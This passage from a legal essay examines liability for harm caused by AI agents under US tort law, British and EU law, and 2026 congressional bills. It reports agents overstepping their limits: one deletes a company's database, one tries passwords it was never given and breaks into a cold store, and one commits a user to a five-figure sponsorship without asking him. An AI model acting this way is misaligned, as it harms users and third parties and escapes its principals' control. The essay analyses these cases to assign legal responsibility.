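Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic about controlling AI agents. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that the way programs interact can restrain an agent, perhaps more reliably than rules restrain people. For instance, a payment system can refuse a transaction. But someone has to build in that refusal, and Railway's system accepted the command that deleted PocketOS's database. Desai and Riedl also reject legal personhood for AI agents and hold that people are responsible for what agents do, but this doesn't settle which people are responsible.

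The company behind the AI agent is a better candidate for legal agent, since it can make promises and pay damages. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), would move the law in that direction by requiring AI agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their users (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Such a duty would help Ana if her agent had picked the risky ticket because it paid the company a larger commission, but would help much less if the agent had picked it to save her money.

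### Defective designs and foreseeable misuse

Product liability concerns the product rather than the user's conduct, and a claim about an AI agent would normally allege a defect in its design or its warnings. The cold store could argue that the design of Bea's agent was defective because the developer could have cheaply stopped it from trying passwords nobody had given it. A claim about warnings would be harder to win, since the cold store would have to show that a better warning would have made Bea restrict the agent.

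Both claims depend on what the developer could foresee, and AI companies have publicly predicted a great deal of harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. The companies can reply that their warnings show they took the dangers seriously. Courts should treat general warnings consistently. If "agents make mistakes" is too vague to show that Bea accepted a risk, a chief executive's remark that AI is dangerous proves little about whether the developer could foresee an agent guessing passwords. An internal report of agents doing so would be much stronger evidence.

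Developers can raise misuse as a defence, but it usually works only if they could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at over 100 mph on tyres tested as safe only up to 85 mph. The tread came off a tyre and he died in the crash. A federal appeals court held Ford liable for failing to warn, because the company had marketed the car for its performance and should have expected people to drive it that fast.

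A carmaker that offers a driving profile called Mad Max would similarly struggle to argue that speeding was unforeseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service doesn't make it unforeseeable, since the company must have thought of it to ban it. But even when misuse was foreseeable, a court can reduce the damages a user recovers under comparative fault.

### When the buyer declines a safety device

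A seller may have a better defence if it offered protection and the buyer turned it down. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a colleague reversed a school bus into Concetta Scarangella, a bus driver, in their employer's parking yard. The manufacturer sold an optional alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed. The employer had not bought it because neighbours already complained about noise, and had told its drivers to use the horn instead.

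New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety device if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer thoroughly understands the product and its use, and knows that the device is available.
2. In some normal uses, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the device in the way they plan to use the product.

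Scarangella's employer, not Scarangella herself, had declined the alarm, and that choice defeated her claim against the manufacturer. The court treated the employer's informed choice as a reason to find that the bus had no defect. Nobody can consent to a risk on another adult's behalf, but the court's reasoning didn't depend on her consent.

A software company that turns off its coding agent's confirmation prompts could meet all three conditions. It knows the product and the prompts, it can run the agent where mistakes do little damage, and it knows which of its systems matter. Most consumers would fail the first condition, and many would fail the third. Ana knows where she is travelling and why, but she can't weigh the risks of a looser setting without knowing the odds and the likely losses.

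The seller's defence is also weaker for a risk setting than for an optional alarm. A bus manufacturer might reasonably leave out a device that costs money and that some buyers don't need. An AI company has already built the confirmation prompt and can leave it on by default at almost no cost. It also keeps running the agent after the sale, whereas a bus manufacturer can't see what happens in its customers' parking yards. If the AI company's records show that users who turned off the prompts are losing money, it can warn them or change the setting.

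The second condition should limit the defence when settings endanger other people. If a driving profile is unreasonably dangerous to pedestrians on any public road, Marcus's informed choice of it shouldn't clear the carmaker of liability. But New York has applied the rule fairly broadly. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York* (2019), the same court refused to exclude rented machines from the rule, even though their operators may have had no say in which devices the rental company bought. Employees whose company configures their AI agents could be in a similar position.

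### The human in the loop as a shield

Developers can also blame a person who approved the agent's action. Charlotte Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), argues that existing liability rules and contracts distance the companies that make AI from the harm it causes. The person who supervises or approves the output, often called the human in the loop, can then shield those companies from liability. Tschider would focus instead on the humans outside the loop, who chose the data and designed and tested the system.

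Shielding the developer from liability is sometimes fair. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares this protection to a rule about prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. A lawyer whose AI tool labels its citations as unverified has the training and time to check them, so Yao would hold the lawyer mainly responsible for filing invented cases. If the tool had presented those cases as real, Yao would hold the developer responsible.

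The comparison is much weaker for a tired user on the fiftieth permission prompt, since hardly anyone in Anthropic's test refused a clearly dangerous command by then. Courts should count the approval against the user only if the user could realistically have caught the mistake.

### Why tort law rarely helps Ana

Negligence law mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property, along with the financial losses that follow, so a cyclist with a broken wrist can recover lost wages. But someone who loses only money usually can't recover it in negligence, a limit American lawyers call the economic loss rule.

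The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) show how strict the rule can be. Gas leaked for months from a storage site near Los Angeles, thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. California's highest court held that the businesses could not sue in negligence for purely financial losses.

Courts give two main reasons for the rule. First, financial losses can spread without clear limit. In a 1931 case about careless accountants, Judge Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Second, people who deal with each other can decide in advance, by contract, who will bear such losses. Courts make exceptions for some close relationships, so a client can sue a careless lawyer for lost money.

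The first reason hardly applies to Ana, since the company knows who its customer is and she lost $450. The second applies better because she has a contract, but she couldn't negotiate it, and it probably limits what she can claim. Few lawyers would take a $450 case anyway. If many users lost money in the same way, a consumer protection agency would be better able to act than any one of them.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the RAND research institute, suggests that lawmakers could extend developers' duty of care beyond physical harm to purely financial harm. If developers owed that duty to everybody, an agent that made a bad trade could expose its developer to claims from any investor affected by the resulting price change. A duty owed only to users who let the agent spend their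 money would avoid most of that problem.

Even then, Ana would have to prove that the company was careless. That would be hard to show from the purchase alone, since the ticket was worth $30 more on average. She could argue more convincingly that a careful company would have made the agent tell her about the 20% risk.

### The Davos sponsorship

Yao proposes that courts decide who is liable by examining how the user and the agent interacted. The main evidence is the log, a timed record of the user's instructions and the agent's actions. Courts would look at the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions:

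1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of sensible intermediate steps connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the harmful step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible, affected third parties or had legal consequences, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

If the agent pursued the user's goal by a method the user hadn't authorised, Yao would treat it like an independent contractor. The user would generally not be liable for the method, but the developer or the business that deployed the agent might be. If the agent replaced the user's goal with its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's business. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

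One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

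The sponsorship was a recognisable way of pursuing the goal Heyneman had given the agent, so the agent was not on a frolic of its own. But he had not authorised a five-figure commitment, and the agent made it without asking him, so Yao applies the contractor comparison. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to payments with no spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman would bear some of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

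This result is sensible, but the comparison with a contractor only partly justifies it. A human contractor who made that deal could be sued personally. Software can't be, so Yao assigns the contractor's liability to the company that built or deployed it. The better reason to hold that company liable is that it could have added a spending cap. A court would also have to address the economic loss rule, because Heyneman, like Ana, lost only money.

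Ana has a weaker case under the four questions. She gave her agent a goal and permission to buy, and the ticket was an ordinary way to pursue that goal. A possible loss of $450 might not make the purchase high-risk, in which case the agent had no duty to ask her first, even though she knew as little about the layover as Heyneman knew about the sponsorship. The framework works better for unusual acts than for ordinary purchases with hidden risks.

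Yao also argues that switching an agent to autonomous mode could increase the user's share of the fault or support assumption of risk, if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. The choice would not give the agent blanket permission for acts with legal consequences. For example, someone who tells an agent to send replies by itself has not agreed to let it invent damaging claims about other people.

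The developer often controls the log, which is the main evidence against it. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever was supposed to keep them. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get used to confirmation steps and stop reading them.

### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") generally can't be convicted of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as running a red light, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and loses the immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time.

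The protection covers only cars that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. If a system relies on constant supervision, the user is still responsible as the driver. An authorised car also couldn't offer a profile that routinely broke the speed limit, because the car must drive legally. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

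An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people, including the user, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer generally can't exclude this liability, except for accidents caused by forbidden software changes or by failing to install safety-critical updates. The insurer owes nothing to a person in charge if their negligence in letting the car drive itself was the only cause of the accident. So Marcus could lose his claim by turning the system on where it was clearly unsuitable, but not merely by agreeing to ride in a self-driving car.

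The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers a much wider range of products, explicitly including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

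Article 15 requires member states to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. A clause stating that use of an AI agent is "at your sole risk" would therefore not defeat the injured person's claim. The preamble says that a company can't make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers. It also says that foreseeable use can include mistakes people make when they lose concentration, which would help a user who, after many approval prompts, approved one they should have refused.

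Under Article 13, a court can reduce or refuse damages if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. A waiver that Marcus signed would have no effect, but a court could still reduce or refuse his damages if he was reading messages when he was supposed to watch the road. A third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective car and a careless driver together injured a cyclist, she could recover all her damages from the manufacturer. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was 33%.

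The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but according to its preamble, purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. Ana would get nothing under it for her missed connection. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position couldn't use it to claim for a deleted business database.

### Proposals in Congress

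The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law rather than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that liability under current laws would work better, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But the legal experts Eastland interviewed doubted that current law was strong enough, and few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by AI agents or how careful developers must be.

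Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. Neither Bea nor the developer intended a break-in.

On 29 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Two days later, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*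 that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill. Stanciuc describes a lower threshold for developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

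In an *Arizona State Law Journal* comment, Pearson (2026) proposes shielding end users from negligence claims because AI models are complex, unpredictable and quick to change.

How the loss is divided in Bea's case depends heavily on the rule. The table simplifies the possible rules and treats each as if it were the only one in force. In each column, nobody did anything worse than act carelessly.

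| Rule | Everyone was careful | Only the developer was careless | Only Bea was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Cold store bears the loss | Developer pays | Bea pays |
| Liability only for recklessness | Cold store bears the loss | Cold store bears the loss | Cold store bears the loss |
| Strict liability for the developer | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays, and may try to recover from Bea |
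| Negligence with a shield for users | Cold store bears the loss | Developer pays | Cold store bears the loss |

A recklessness rule would leave the cold store worse off than today if it replaced ordinary negligence law, but not if it added another ground for suing. The relationship between federal and state law therefore matters. A separate Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

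The case for strict liability is strongest in the first column. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Under a negligence rule, the cold store pays for a technology it didn't choose, while the developer and Bea enjoy the benefits. A developer that expects to pay under strict liability also has a reason to look for precautions that a court wouldn't think to require. At Hawley's Senate hearing, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University said the common law was flexible enough to deal with AI but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, Roll Call reports.

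However, strict liability could make developers pay for harm that only the user could have prevented. Developers might then raise prices or remove useful features. Several Republican senators at the hearing stressed the need to keep up with China. Competition with China is a reason to care about the cost of any liability rule, but not a reason to put that cost on the cold store instead of the industry that creates the risk.

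Some proposals combine the rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's final share based on its contribution to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. The institute's companion bill would make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a spoiled freezer. Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, a business that deployed an AI system could be liable for misusing it, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

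Pearson's shield makes sense for a consumer who uses a popular agent as intended, though such a person would rarely be negligent anyway. It is harder to defend for a business that ignored earlier break-ins, because the cold store would bear the loss from a danger the business knew about and could have stopped.

By early December 2026, none of these proposals was reported to have become law. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are preparing AI bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them. For now, a court would decide Bea's case mainly under state law.
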